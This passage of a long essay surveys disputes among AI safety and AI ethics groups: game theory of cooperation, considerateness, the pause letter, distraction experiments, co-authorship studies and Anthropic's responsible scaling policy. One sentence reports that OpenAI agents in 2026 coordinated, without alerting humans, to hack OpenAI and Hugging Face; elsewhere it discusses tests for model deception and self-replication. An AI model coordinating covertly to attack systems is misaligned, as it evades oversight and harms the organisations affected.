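Whatever Vi does, Emacs gains 10 by working on its own booth, and the same is true for Vi. But if both reason like this, each gets 7.5 instead of the 10 it could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Tomasik suggests the clubs can escape it because the fair will probably happen again next year, when each will remember how the other behaved.

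His numbers can also be used to work out when restraint stops being worthwhile, although he does not take them that far. If each club counts a rival's signup as minus h of its own, each gets 20 × (1 − h) when both help and 15 × (1 − h) when neither does. Helping each other is better as long as h is less than 1, meaning each club thinks its rival's success does less harm than its own success does good. If h is more than 1, mutual help leaves both worse off by their own standards.

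The case for cooperating also depends on how likely the clubs are to meet again. With Tomasik's original figures, suppose that each club stops helping for good once the other has failed to help. A club that cheats gets 20 at that fair and 7.5 at every later one, while a club that keeps helping gets 10 each time. Helping is the better choice only if, after each fair, there is at least an 80 per cent chance of another. People who expect superintelligence within a few years may not expect many more rounds, so this argument gives them less reason to cooperate.

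Tomasik also gives reasons for tolerance that do not depend on meeting the same rival again. Third parties notice who is fair-minded, and each act of tolerance slightly strengthens a norm that protects everyone. Someone who opposes a rival's values might have held them if raised differently, and may still come to hold them, which is some reason to think they aren't worthless. But Tomasik thinks a group has to go on the offensive when niceness keeps failing, and that Barack Obama's attempts to compromise with Republicans repeatedly won nothing in return.

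### Trust and private conduct

When members of a movement treat one another badly, the rest of the movement also suffers. Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt argue in *Considering Considerateness* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017) that people doing important work together should be more considerate than ordinary morality requires. By considerate they mean being guided, in personal dealings and communications, by how others would like one to behave. The direct benefit is small, since a friendly message only briefly improves someone's day. The indirect benefits, to trust and reputation, are larger. People who don't trust one another have to spend money on locks and alarms, and they avoid any agreement that is hard to check. Someone who behaves badly inside a movement damages her own reputation and the trust among its members. If outsiders see it, she may also damage the movement's reputation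 and make people in general a little less trusting.

Schubert and colleagues make an exception for discouraging bad behaviour, when other people may stop being friendly, respectful or cooperative towards the person responsible. These people should still be honest, because observers will take dishonesty as a sign of how they behave in general. Schubert and colleagues also advise them to explain openly why they have become less friendly, which strengthens the deterrent and limits the damage to trust.

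All this assumes that the movement does valuable work. A critic who thinks most AI safety work makes things worse has little reason to want the people doing it to trust one another more. Schubert and colleagues treat considerateness as an investment, and they accept that it is worth less to people who think the next few years matter most.

A group can also harm an ally in secret. In *Integrity for consequentialists*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) offers a rule for such cases. He chooses between actions by their consequences, but imagines that choosing an action causes everyone to know that he is the kind of person who would choose it.

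Suppose the director of a safety group is considering privately telling a donor that another group has poor judgement. Under Christiano's rule, she must weigh the harm that would follow if the other group had known all along that she would do this. If she would say it only when a donor asked and she had good evidence, the other group might accept that, and she could go ahead. If she would do it whenever she wanted the grant for herself, the harm would be much greater. Christiano told a commenter that he uses the rule in much this way when he wants to say something mean about someone who is absent.

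Christiano defends acting as if no secret will stay secret, even though most do, on the grounds that people react more strongly to misconduct they were unlikely to discover. If Alice's chance of catching Bob falls from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, she needs a penalty ten times as large to deter him equally. One commenter doubted that real people's anger increases in this proportion. Another argued that people trust those who keep to ordinary standards of decency, so someone who follows a private definition of integrity may earn little trust.

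Christiano is less strict about honesty than Schubert and colleagues. He wrote that he would probably lie if even refusing to answer a question would reveal something he wanted to keep secret. He has become less willing to retaliate. In 2016 he was willing to hurt people who had wronged him because they thought they could get away with it, even if hurting them did no direct good. About six years later he said he was mostly unwilling to do so unless they had accepted the penalty in advance, for example in a contract. A coalition of safety groups could write such penalties into its membership terms.

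### The case for having enemies

Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI thinks nice people need the opposite advice. *How to think about enemies* argues that Greenpeace is the enemy of readers who want to limit climate change with nuclear power, carbon capture and emissions trading. By his definition, enemies have lasting and contradictory interests, expect no reconciliation soon, and so will predictably work against each other, but they need not be evil. In 2019 Greenpeace USA and more than 600 other organisations told the US Congress that they would "vigorously oppose" legislation promoting such technologies and market schemes. Alfour accepts that most of Greenpeace's supporters may be kind people who care about the climate, but he argues that readers who refuse to see it as an opponent will still lose to it.

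Alfour says that having an enemy does not justify gratuitously insulting it or destroying its property, and that the law and one's own morals still apply. Enemies usually share some interests, and he thinks they negotiate more willingly with someone able to fight back. In later comments, he says that the same group can be an enemy and an ally at once.

Alfour also believes that people who feared extinction helped DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic because they had friends there and did not think of the companies as enemies. One of his examples is Christiano, whose safety research at OpenAI included training models on human judgements of their answers, a method that was important to ChatGPT. Alfour argues that anyone who had seen OpenAI as an enemy would have expected it to use safety research to build more powerful products.

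A commenter on the Greenpeace essay thought an accusation like this needed better evidence. The letter to Congress was mainly about fossil fuels, and with so many signatories, some may have signed it as a compromise despite disliking parts of it. The commenter accepted that Greenpeace opposes nuclear power, which is easy to document. But Alfour had also called every dollar it receives a loss, at least to a first approximation, and to support that he would have to show that Greenpeace does more harm than good overall. The commenter proposed that anyone whose writing will make readers think worse of a real organisation should cite sources as a journalist would. Alfour called this a selective demand for rigour that would bias people towards speaking well of one another. The commenter replied that strict standards improve criticism without softening it.

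The commenter's argument is stronger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each dollar given to Greenpeace does 3 units of good by making people care about the climate and 2 units of harm by delaying reactors. Supporters of nuclear power would be right to fight its campaigns against reactors, but wrong to want it to have less money. Alfour shows that Greenpeace works against them on one issue, but his claim about its money needs a separate argument.

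Alfour makes a similar leap about AI safety groups. In an essay, he uses the name "the Spectre" for a tendency to do anything except tell politicians plainly about extinction. He calls this tendency actively harmful and counts evaluators, think tanks and the philanthropists who fund them as part of it. As evidence that plain speaking works, he cites the UK lawmakers who back ControlAI's campaign. A commenter found that only 35 of the 112 supporters were members of the House of Commons, which has 650. Searches on five of those members turned up one speech about superintelligence, by Ben Lake, much of it about experiments by Apollo, which evaluates AI models.

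Alfour replied that his essay was not a report on ControlAI's impact. He said experts had wrongly told ControlAI that it could not talk to politicians about extinction. That is a fair defence of ControlAI's campaign, but it does not show that the other groups' work does harm. Lake's speech suggests that evaluators had made ControlAI's work easier.

### Seeking power and provoking a backlash

Alfour wants safety groups to become strong enough to win, but Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, warned that trying to become strong creates opponents. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), he calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, and favours people who share its concerns when awarding jobs and grants. Ngo does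 not accuse anyone of selfishness, but outsiders cannot easily check a group's motives, so they often judge it by its effect on the balance of power. He lists hostile journalism, criticism of billionaire philanthropy and a movement for open-source AI among the results, and expects power struggles to get harder as people who are very good at winning them take an interest in AI.

Ngo proposes two remedies. The first is for groups to build legitimacy by informing the public or designing ways to stop power from becoming too concentrated, which makes them less likely to look as if they want power for themselves. The second is to focus on competence, because he thinks decision-makers' ability to respond sensibly to a confusing and stressful situation matters more than whether they already worry about AI. He later added that nobody should think it is their job to ensure that AI goes well, because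 people who think so try to control anyone who might spoil their plan. This last point is the most relevant to allies, since a group that believes only its own strategy can succeed will tend to see every other group as an obstacle.

Readers objected that OpenAI was seeking far more power than any safety charity and might benefit if the charities had less influence. Ngo then disclosed his employer and added that AI companies are strongly power-seeking too. His job does not refute his argument, but it is a reason to look for people outside AI companies who reach the same conclusion.

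Others object to the argument itself. Mike Levine, on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the idea that AI safety groups started the conflict with industry. He says it treats unregulated industry as the natural order and any attempt at oversight as a first strike. A later reviewer of Ngo's essay thinks that AI safety would have become a partisan issue in the United States once it became prominent, whatever safety groups did. If so, legitimacy and competence may still be worth having, but they will not prevent the backlash.

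### Six tests for opposing an ally

Tomasik would fight a group that kept exploiting him, and Alfour would negotiate with Greenpeace, so the two are closer than they sound. Their arguments and the others suggest six questions for a group that is thinking of opposing an ally:

1. Does the other group's work do harm, or only less good?
2. How sure is the critic, and do independent judges agree?
3. Has the critic tried a cheaper remedy, such as private criticism or an amendment?
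4. Would the target recognise the critic's description of its view?
5. Is the target a proposal, an organisation or a person?
6. What change would end the opposition?

Alfour and Tomasik both raise the question of harm. Alfour distinguishes between a group that prefers a different solution and one that fights yours. In Tomasik's example, two sides benefit from helping each other until each side's success does more harm than the other's does good. A critic might answer that spending money on mediocre work is itself a harm because it leaves less for better work, and Alfour says something similar about the Spectre. But nearly every group takes money that another could have used, so by that definition almost every group would have grounds to oppose almost every other.

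The commenters who asked Alfour for sources, and the readers who asked about Ngo's employer, had reason to want independent judgement. Suppose a critic is undecided about whether an ally's bill would do harm, then finds evidence that makes her 70 per cent sure it would. If an equally reliable judge with separate evidence reaches the opposite conclusion, her confidence should fall to 50 per cent, and if a second such judge agrees with the first, it should fall to 30. A critic who consults nobody is exposed to the unilateralist's curse. Confident judgements about other groups can also prove wrong. *Hot take*, a 2024 post that calls the AI safety movement too sectarian, predicted that Anthropic would lose relevance and that METR would do little or no good. Anthropic became one of the leading developers, and a DeepMind employee replied to the post that METR had already influenced them.

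Tomasik advises trying a milder remedy first, since a group that expects betrayal may bring it about. This also fits Critch's view that conflict can be constructive, because an amendment may fix a bill that a public campaign would defeat. Alfour would be suspicious of this advice, as he describes people who agree that one must sometimes fight but reject every plan for doing so. A deadline addresses most of this worry. The critic can give a bill's sponsor two weeks to respond, or a day if the vote is near.

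The main support for describing an opponent's view fairly comes from Schubert and colleagues, who think people should stay honest even with those who behave badly and should clearly state important arguments against their own position. Christiano's rule covers what a critic says in private. Alfour failed to describe an opponent's view fairly, according to a commenter who complained that he had never explained why Greenpeace opposes market schemes. One possible reason for its opposition is that a rich country could pay a poor country's dictator to ruin the environment there. The target of a criticism should be able to agree with the account of its beliefs, even if it rejects the criticism. Critics who accuse allies of lying, as some did in the dispute over company safety policies, need documents instead, because the accused are unlikely to agree with such an account.

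The replies to Critch about condemning acts rather than people give the best reason to ask what a critic is opposing. A critic needs more evidence to oppose a larger target. To oppose a proposal, she has to show that it would do harm. To oppose an organisation, she has to show that its work does harm overall, which Alfour's case against Greenpeace fails to do. To oppose a person, she needs evidence about that person's own conduct, such as a record of deceiving allies rather than a mistaken opinion about a treaty.

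Finally, a critic should know what would make her stop. Tomasik would start helping again once the other side cooperated, and Schubert and colleagues want people to explain why they have stopped being friendly, which tells the target what to change. Alfour gives his enemies fewer ways to end the conflict. He expects Greenpeace to oppose nuclear power for as long as it exists, and says AI companies will remain enemies until they build superintelligence or something durably prevents them. He may be right about both, but a target that can do nothing to end the opposition has no reason to improve. If a critic says she will support a bill once it requires independent audits, its sponsor knows what to offer, and everyone else can see whether she keeps her word.

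## Present harms or future catastrophe: AI ethics and AI safety

People in AI ethics often accuse AI safety groups of doing harm as well as choosing the wrong priority, and some people in AI safety have been just as dismissive of them. The dispute was already bitter in August 2022, when Vox's *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* described two camps that "sometimes stridently dislike each other". Ethics researchers thought safety researchers were obsessed with problems that might never arise. Many safety researchers thought much of the ethics work inside AI companies was public relations.

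### The pause letter and the reply

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* brought the dispute to a wider public. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The letter received 31,810 signatures.

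The letter's signatories raised both present and future harms. They asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs, and whether people should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". As evidence that AI poses profound risks, the first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. "Stochastic parrot" is their name for a language model, which they think strings words together by probability without understanding them.

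Gebru and her co-authors did not welcome the citation. In a reply published by her institute, DAIR (2023), they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, and that the letter addressed none of the harm AI was already doing. They listed worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media that repeats old prejudices, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to be accountable for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including artists whose work companies had taken and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

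Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, made a more personal objection in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She also pointed out that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", which is a serious flaw in a proposed ban.

The letter did address some present harms. It mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, and it called for legal liability for harm caused by AI, which is close to what DAIR wanted. But it proposed nothing for exploited workers or people whose data companies had taken. The deeper disagreement was about the reasons for acting. DAIR thought that talk of powerful digital minds was itself harmful, because it encourages people to trust chatbots too much and to blame the machine instead of the company that built it.

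### The distraction argument

The argument that future risks distract from present ones starts from the limits on newspapers' space, foundations' money and legislators' time. Gebru compared the constant talk of extinction to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with so much traffic that nobody else can use it. VentureBeat's *AI experts challenge ‘doomer’ narrative, including ‘extinction risk’ claims* reported her comparison in May 2023, just after hundreds of experts had signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told VentureBeat that repetition was making people believe that only threats to civilisation as a whole mattered. He added that the voices this drowns out often come from marginalised communities, which have experienced similar harms before.

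Scarcity alone would only be a reason to share resources fairly, but Loi and colleagues argue that fair sharing is impossible with people who calculate the way many longtermists do. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, so the lives that extinction would prevent outweigh any present injustice, even if extinction is unlikely. Loi and colleagues think this calculation has already affected budgets and politics. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, and a fellowship through which it placed someone in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI.

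The last part of the argument is that AI companies benefit from warnings about extinction. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the reasons critics have given. Besides improving a product's image and attracting investment, as the AI Now Institute complains, such warnings can help a company recruit staff, lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and draw regulators' attention away from copyright and surveillance. Loi and colleagues add that a warning about superintelligence doesn't threaten a company's profits, because the company keeps making money if it can control its AI, and nobody will be left to care about the money if it can't.

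That last point applies better to warnings than to the policies that safety groups propose. A six-month halt in training, for example, would threaten profits at once. A warning can also be true even if it is useful to a company, and someone who believes it has to weigh the benefit to the company against the danger.

### Scale and irreversibility

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about future systems. CNN asked him why he hadn't spoken up when Google pushed Gebru out in 2020. He bluntly gave the safety side's answer, saying that her concerns weren't "as existentially serious" as the possibility of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

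The argument from scale works even if only people alive today count, because a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion of them is equivalent, on average, to 80 million deaths. The argument from irreversibility is that societies can correct most harms after they occur, but not extinction. If biased software refuses people loans, a court can compensate them and a regulator can withdraw the software. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors warned in *Managing AI risks in an era of rapid progress* (quoted in *On the origin of Earth’s Universal BioConsciousness*) that "we may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems". *Big bang, low bar* responds to a Nature editorial that told readers to stop talking about AI doomsday. Its title fairly summarises the safety side's position that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people should worry about it.

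The comparison then depends on how likely extinction is. If the chance were one in a billion, the same calculation would give 8 deaths instead of 80 million, and biased medical software might easily be worse. Loi and colleagues object that such probabilities are expert opinions about something unprecedented, whereas anyone can check the odds of a coin toss by tossing the coin repeatedly. They also think that no benefit elsewhere, however large, can outweigh basic rights. Bristow and colleagues identify the probability of uncontrollable AI systems as one of the main differences between the two sides. Safety researchers generally expect such systems to become possible if progress continues, while ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future.

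Irreversibility can also be a reason to care about present harms. Loi and colleagues describe a path on which human rights violations erode democracy, weaker democracies fail to coordinate, and governments then cannot deal with any threat to humanity's survival. They claim that longtermists neglect such paths, but admit that this claim needs more research. If the path is plausible, even a safety group that cares only about extinction has reason to support some ethics work.

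Some people in AI safety never accepted Hinton's ranking. Research fellows at the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, wrote in *AI’s future worries us. So does AI’s present* (The Boston Globe, 2023) that people should avoid rhetoric like his. They argued that playing down present harms helps only the companies. They also attributed both present and future harms to companies' incentives to put their own interests ahead of everyone else's. Bristow and colleagues report that some ethics researchers want safety researchers to admit that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. The fellows came close to doing so when they wrote that such talk, without regulation, might be little more than free advertising.

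### Testing the distraction argument

For years, both sides made confident claims about distraction without much evidence. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one of these claims, that reading about extinction makes people worry less about the harm AI does now. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 from the United Kingdom and the rest from the United States.

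Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about either its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter.

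In the first and third studies, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't reduce ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first study and by a statistically doubtful 0.12 in the third. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

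The second study came closest to finding a distraction effect. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they were testing, this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The third study, which was larger and asked each participant to rate more statements, found a rise of 0.11 points that could easily be chance. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

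*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That goes too far, because people can rate every harm nine out of ten in a survey, but a minister with time for one bill has to choose between them. The experiments also measured the immediate effect of five headlines, whereas Riedl was worried about repetition over months. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI systems as human, more carefully treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual minds and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

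There is less evidence about institutions, and it is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of publicity about extinction, still covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, more per year than its previous grant. But at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and only one dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. The British government said existing international bodies were better placed to handle the other harms.

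Nobody knows what the order, the grant or the summit would have looked like without warnings about extinction. Nor does anyone know where Open Philanthropy's $336 million would otherwise have gone, since a funder trying to prevent catastrophe might have spent it on pandemics rather than AI ethics. A better test would track a limited budget or schedule, such as one foundation's AI grants or one parliamentary committee's hearings, through a sudden increase in warnings. If the share that went to present harms fell there but not at similar institutions that ignored the warnings, the distraction argument would have much stronger support.

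Until somebody does this, the argument from scarcity remains plausible where budgets really are fixed. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) applies it to researchers, saying they should deal with more urgent harms first, especially as their resources become more limited.

### How separate the two fields are

Bias, surveillance and loss of control overlap enough as research subjects that the people studying them might be expected to work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how often they do. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then checked the results with a language model, which left 6,442 papers. Papers with terms from only one list were classed as pure safety or pure ethics, and fewer than 10 per cent were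 mixed, with terms from both.

They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, and linked those who had co-written one. Of those links, 83.1 per cent joined people in the same category. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the figure rose to 90.7 per cent, so a fairly small group accounted for many of the links between the fields.

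They found that 58.0 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between safety researchers and ethics researchers ran through the best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of the concentration arises because a few prolific people connect almost any network of co-authors. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9 per cent of safety and ethics pairs were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels, which is a real but moderate gap.

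Roytburg and Miller call the divide a schism, a word that Bender had rejected in 2023. OODA Loop's *Talking about a ‘schism’ is ahistorical* (2023) quotes her as saying that a schism requires something that was once whole, and she thinks the two fields never were. Roytburg and Miller's study also found that 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both lists, which fits neither description. Some of these people may have mentioned fairness only once, in a paper about something else, but the figure still suggests that many researchers are less tribal than the public argument.

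The study can't show why the fields are separate. Researchers in computer vision and machine translation probably don't write many papers together either, and nobody thinks they are in conflict. The study also counts only co-authorship at conferences, so it misses people who read and cite each other's work. But its practical suggestions don't depend on why the fields are separate. Safety researchers have developed ways to examine the inner workings of a model, which auditors could use to look for discrimination. Roytburg and Miller also propose tests that a model would pass only if it both resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards and treated different groups fairly.

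### What "near-term" and "long-term" mean

People often describe the dispute as one between near-term and long-term concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that this merges four separate distinctions:

- **Capabilities:** whether to study today's AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether to study effects on society now or far into the future.
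- **Certainty:** whether to study problems that researchers understand well or more speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** whether to study harms of every size or give priority to the largest.

Each is a matter of degree, and an issue can be near-term in one sense and long-term in another. Software that discriminates in hiring already exists, but if it becomes widespread, it could entrench inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers neglect such lasting effects of present systems because the usual labels obscure them.

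The labels also cause people to argue with positions nobody holds. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superintelligence was not a threat, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom, whose book Etzioni was criticising, had never claimed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom was about whether anyone could usefully work on the problem yet, which the survey did not address.

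Separating the four distinctions shows which arguments have become outdated, though it won't end the dispute, since some people think that those who are worst off today should come first. Texas Public Radio reported that in 2026 groups of OpenAI's AI agents worked together, without alerting any humans, to hack OpenAI itself and the software platform Hugging Face, where Mitchell was working when she criticised the pause letter. The hack was a present harm from an existing system, and also a small example of the loss of control that safety researchers had been predicting.

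### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose that the two sides cooperate without settling their differences. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people support the same practical decision for different reasons and leave those reasons unresolved. They think it suits urgent problems where the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon. They say that agreements of this kind made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

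One of their examples is a law to restrict AI tools that governments or companies could use to monitor people and secretly steer their behaviour. An ethics group might support it because of surveillance today, and a safety group because a future government with much better tools could permanently lock in its own values. The two groups could help draft the same law without either having to persuade the other about superintelligence.

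Stix and Maas assume that policymakers listen more to a united community, and they cite history in support. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s largely agreed on concrete goals, and they helped bring about the 1972 treaty between the superpowers that limited such defences. Nanotechnology researchers feuded publicly in 2003 and, according to Stix and Maas, missed a chance to influence policy. A handful of cases is weak evidence, since the treaty had many other causes.

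They acknowledge that nobody knows when the agreement will break down, because nobody has examined the underlying disagreement, and that a change in AI could end it suddenly. They also warn that acting early on one policy may stop a conversation that would have led both sides to a better one. The worst result, in their view, would be an agreement on something vague, such as "responsible AI development", which would hide the disagreement without producing a usable rule. They therefore recommend agreeing only on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

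The argument over scarce resources can also return after a law has passed. If both sides win a new AI regulator with 100 staff, someone still has to decide how many will investigate biased hiring software and how many will test new models for dangerous abilities. The groups could avoid some of this conflict by getting the division of staff written into the law, if they can agree on it.

Audits are a promising place to start cooperating, because much of the work addresses both present harms and future risks. A 2023 article in TIME pointed out that auditors had already exposed bias in facial recognition and might later catch systems that were escaping human control. Licensing is harder, because a policy that unites some groups from each side may still seem to others to favour the industry. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice (now Encode) published a joint letter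 on AI licensing that called for three US policies to deal with both current and future harms. But in May, Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, had told VentureBeat that critics were right to attack licensing as a way for large companies to write their own rules.

### The two sides in 2026

By 2026, many safety campaigners were talking much more about present harms. In March the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, and a coalition of other groups released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its preamble warns about privacy, childhood, jobs and unaccountable power. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), the supporters included labour unions, progressives, faith groups and the conservative Steve Bannon. One of the declaration's five themes is avoiding the concentration of power, which DAIR had accused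 the institute three years earlier of ignoring. But the declaration contains 34 principles, and Stix and Maas expected agreement on principles to be the easiest to reach and the least useful. Groups from both sides had a more specific shared cause in opposing preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject.

Safety campaigners also had a practical reason to change their message. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a March 2026 randomised trial in which the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. Human extinction was the least effective subject, with a score of 14 out of 100. People often don't do what they say they will, but the result is some evidence against the view that extinction is the best subject for recruiting a mass movement.

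The two sides also had a common opponent. Texas Public Radio describes a faction of "effective accelerationists", who play down critics' safety concerns and want companies to develop AI as fast as possible. A group that wants fair hiring software and a group that wants a treaty on superintelligence would both lose if that faction succeeded in keeping AI unregulated.

The two sides' views had changed less. Loi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that genuine dialogue was impossible as long as longtermists gave overwhelming weight to unlikely extinction scenarios. That may be true of a debate about what matters most, but a joint campaign for audits does not require the two sides to settle that debate.

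*AI as Normal Technology* rejects warnings about extinction from AI, but agrees with safety groups and effective altruists that governments spend far too little on preparing for catastrophes. It objects to addressing AI's contribution to pandemics by changing the AI, and would rather make society more resilient. A safety group could support more resilience for its own reasons. In 2019, before COVID, a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank said adequate preparation for pandemics would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries, but governments did not pay for it.

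## Company safety policies or a pause: the dispute over responsible scaling, 2023 to 2026

In the autumn of 2023, people who agreed that advanced AI might kill everyone argued over whether companies' own safety policies would help prevent it. Supporters hoped the policies would make companies stop in time and give governments something to turn into law. Critics thought they would let companies carry on while looking careful. Some of the predictions each side made can now be checked, because the company that started the trend withdrew its main promise in February 2026.

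### How Anthropic's 2023 policy worked

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR, had been developing the idea, and ARC Evals advised Anthropic on its version. The policy covered only catastrophes that an AI model would directly cause, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

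Anthropic sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A chess program would be ASL-1. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, because the dangerous information it gave was either no better than a search engine's or too unreliable to be much use. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it passed half of a set of tests of its ability to survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

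Higher levels required stronger safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would need security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal it and even a state could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic could release the model only if leading experts had tried and failed to get its help in causing a catastrophe.

Anthropic also tried to ensure it would notice a dangerous model in time. It planned to test for the next level after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in training methods. It aimed to set the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If that point were 60 units, the tests would give a warning at 10. A model that avoided a warning at 9.9 units would be tested again at 39.6, still well short of 60.

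If a test gave a warning and the safeguards were missing, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, the company could continue after writing a better one. Otherwise it would wait until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down access to its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and consider deleting them. The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

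Anthropic allowed itself to loosen these rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent catastrophe, but only after consulting governments. Competition alone was not supposed to be an excuse, and according to a footnote, other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have them too. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's interest in such policies, called the company's commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP.

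### The case for RSPs

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had helped draft the policy, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some idea of when it should end, and should campaign to get that condition written into RSPs. He was glad that people were building public support for a pause, but thought they were not asking for any policy specific enough for a company or government to adopt.

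Hubinger described one way that RSPs could lead to safety. Companies would promise to stop when their models reached certain abilities, and governments would turn those promises into law for everyone. Meanwhile, researchers would learn to understand the inner workings of models well enough to detect deception. By the time models might be able to take over, the law would forbid companies to go further until their models had passed an inspection for deception. This inspection was essential because existing tests could show what a model was able to do if it tried, but not what it would try to do.

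He thought this was politically easier than an immediate pause, because companies give up future profits more willingly than present ones, and governments know what to do when 80 per cent of an industry follows a safety standard and the rest ignores it. Still, he was very worried that the plan could fail at any step.

Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, had helped METR develop RSPs. He was married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Karnofsky wrote that if it were up to him, the whole world would pause immediately and stop making the most useful AI hardware. But he feared that campaigners would get only a partial pause. A temporary ban on large training runs, for example, might leave companies free to stockpile chips and improve their methods, so progress could be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended.

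Karnofsky called responsible scaling policies (RSPs) a "robustly good compromise" with people whose views differed from his. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away can still agree that a company should stop if its tests show that the danger has arrived. He also considered whether RSPs might make governments less likely to pass stricter laws. He expected that governments with strong public support for regulation would treat company policies as a minimum, and that without such support, voluntary conditions for a pause would be a major benefit. This reasoning assumes that RSPs don't affect public support for regulation, which some critics disputed.

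In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano estimated that very good RSPs might cut the risk tenfold. One reader found this wildly optimistic because he thought even a strong international treaty would cut the chance of catastrophe only from about 60 per cent to 50. He expected the technical problem to be either fairly easy or too hard to solve in a few extra years. Christiano replied that his estimate assumed international regulation, so it did not apply to what Anthropic could do alone. He added that really good RSPs would force a much longer pause if the problem turned out to be extremely hard. He also wrote that he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder.

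### The case against them

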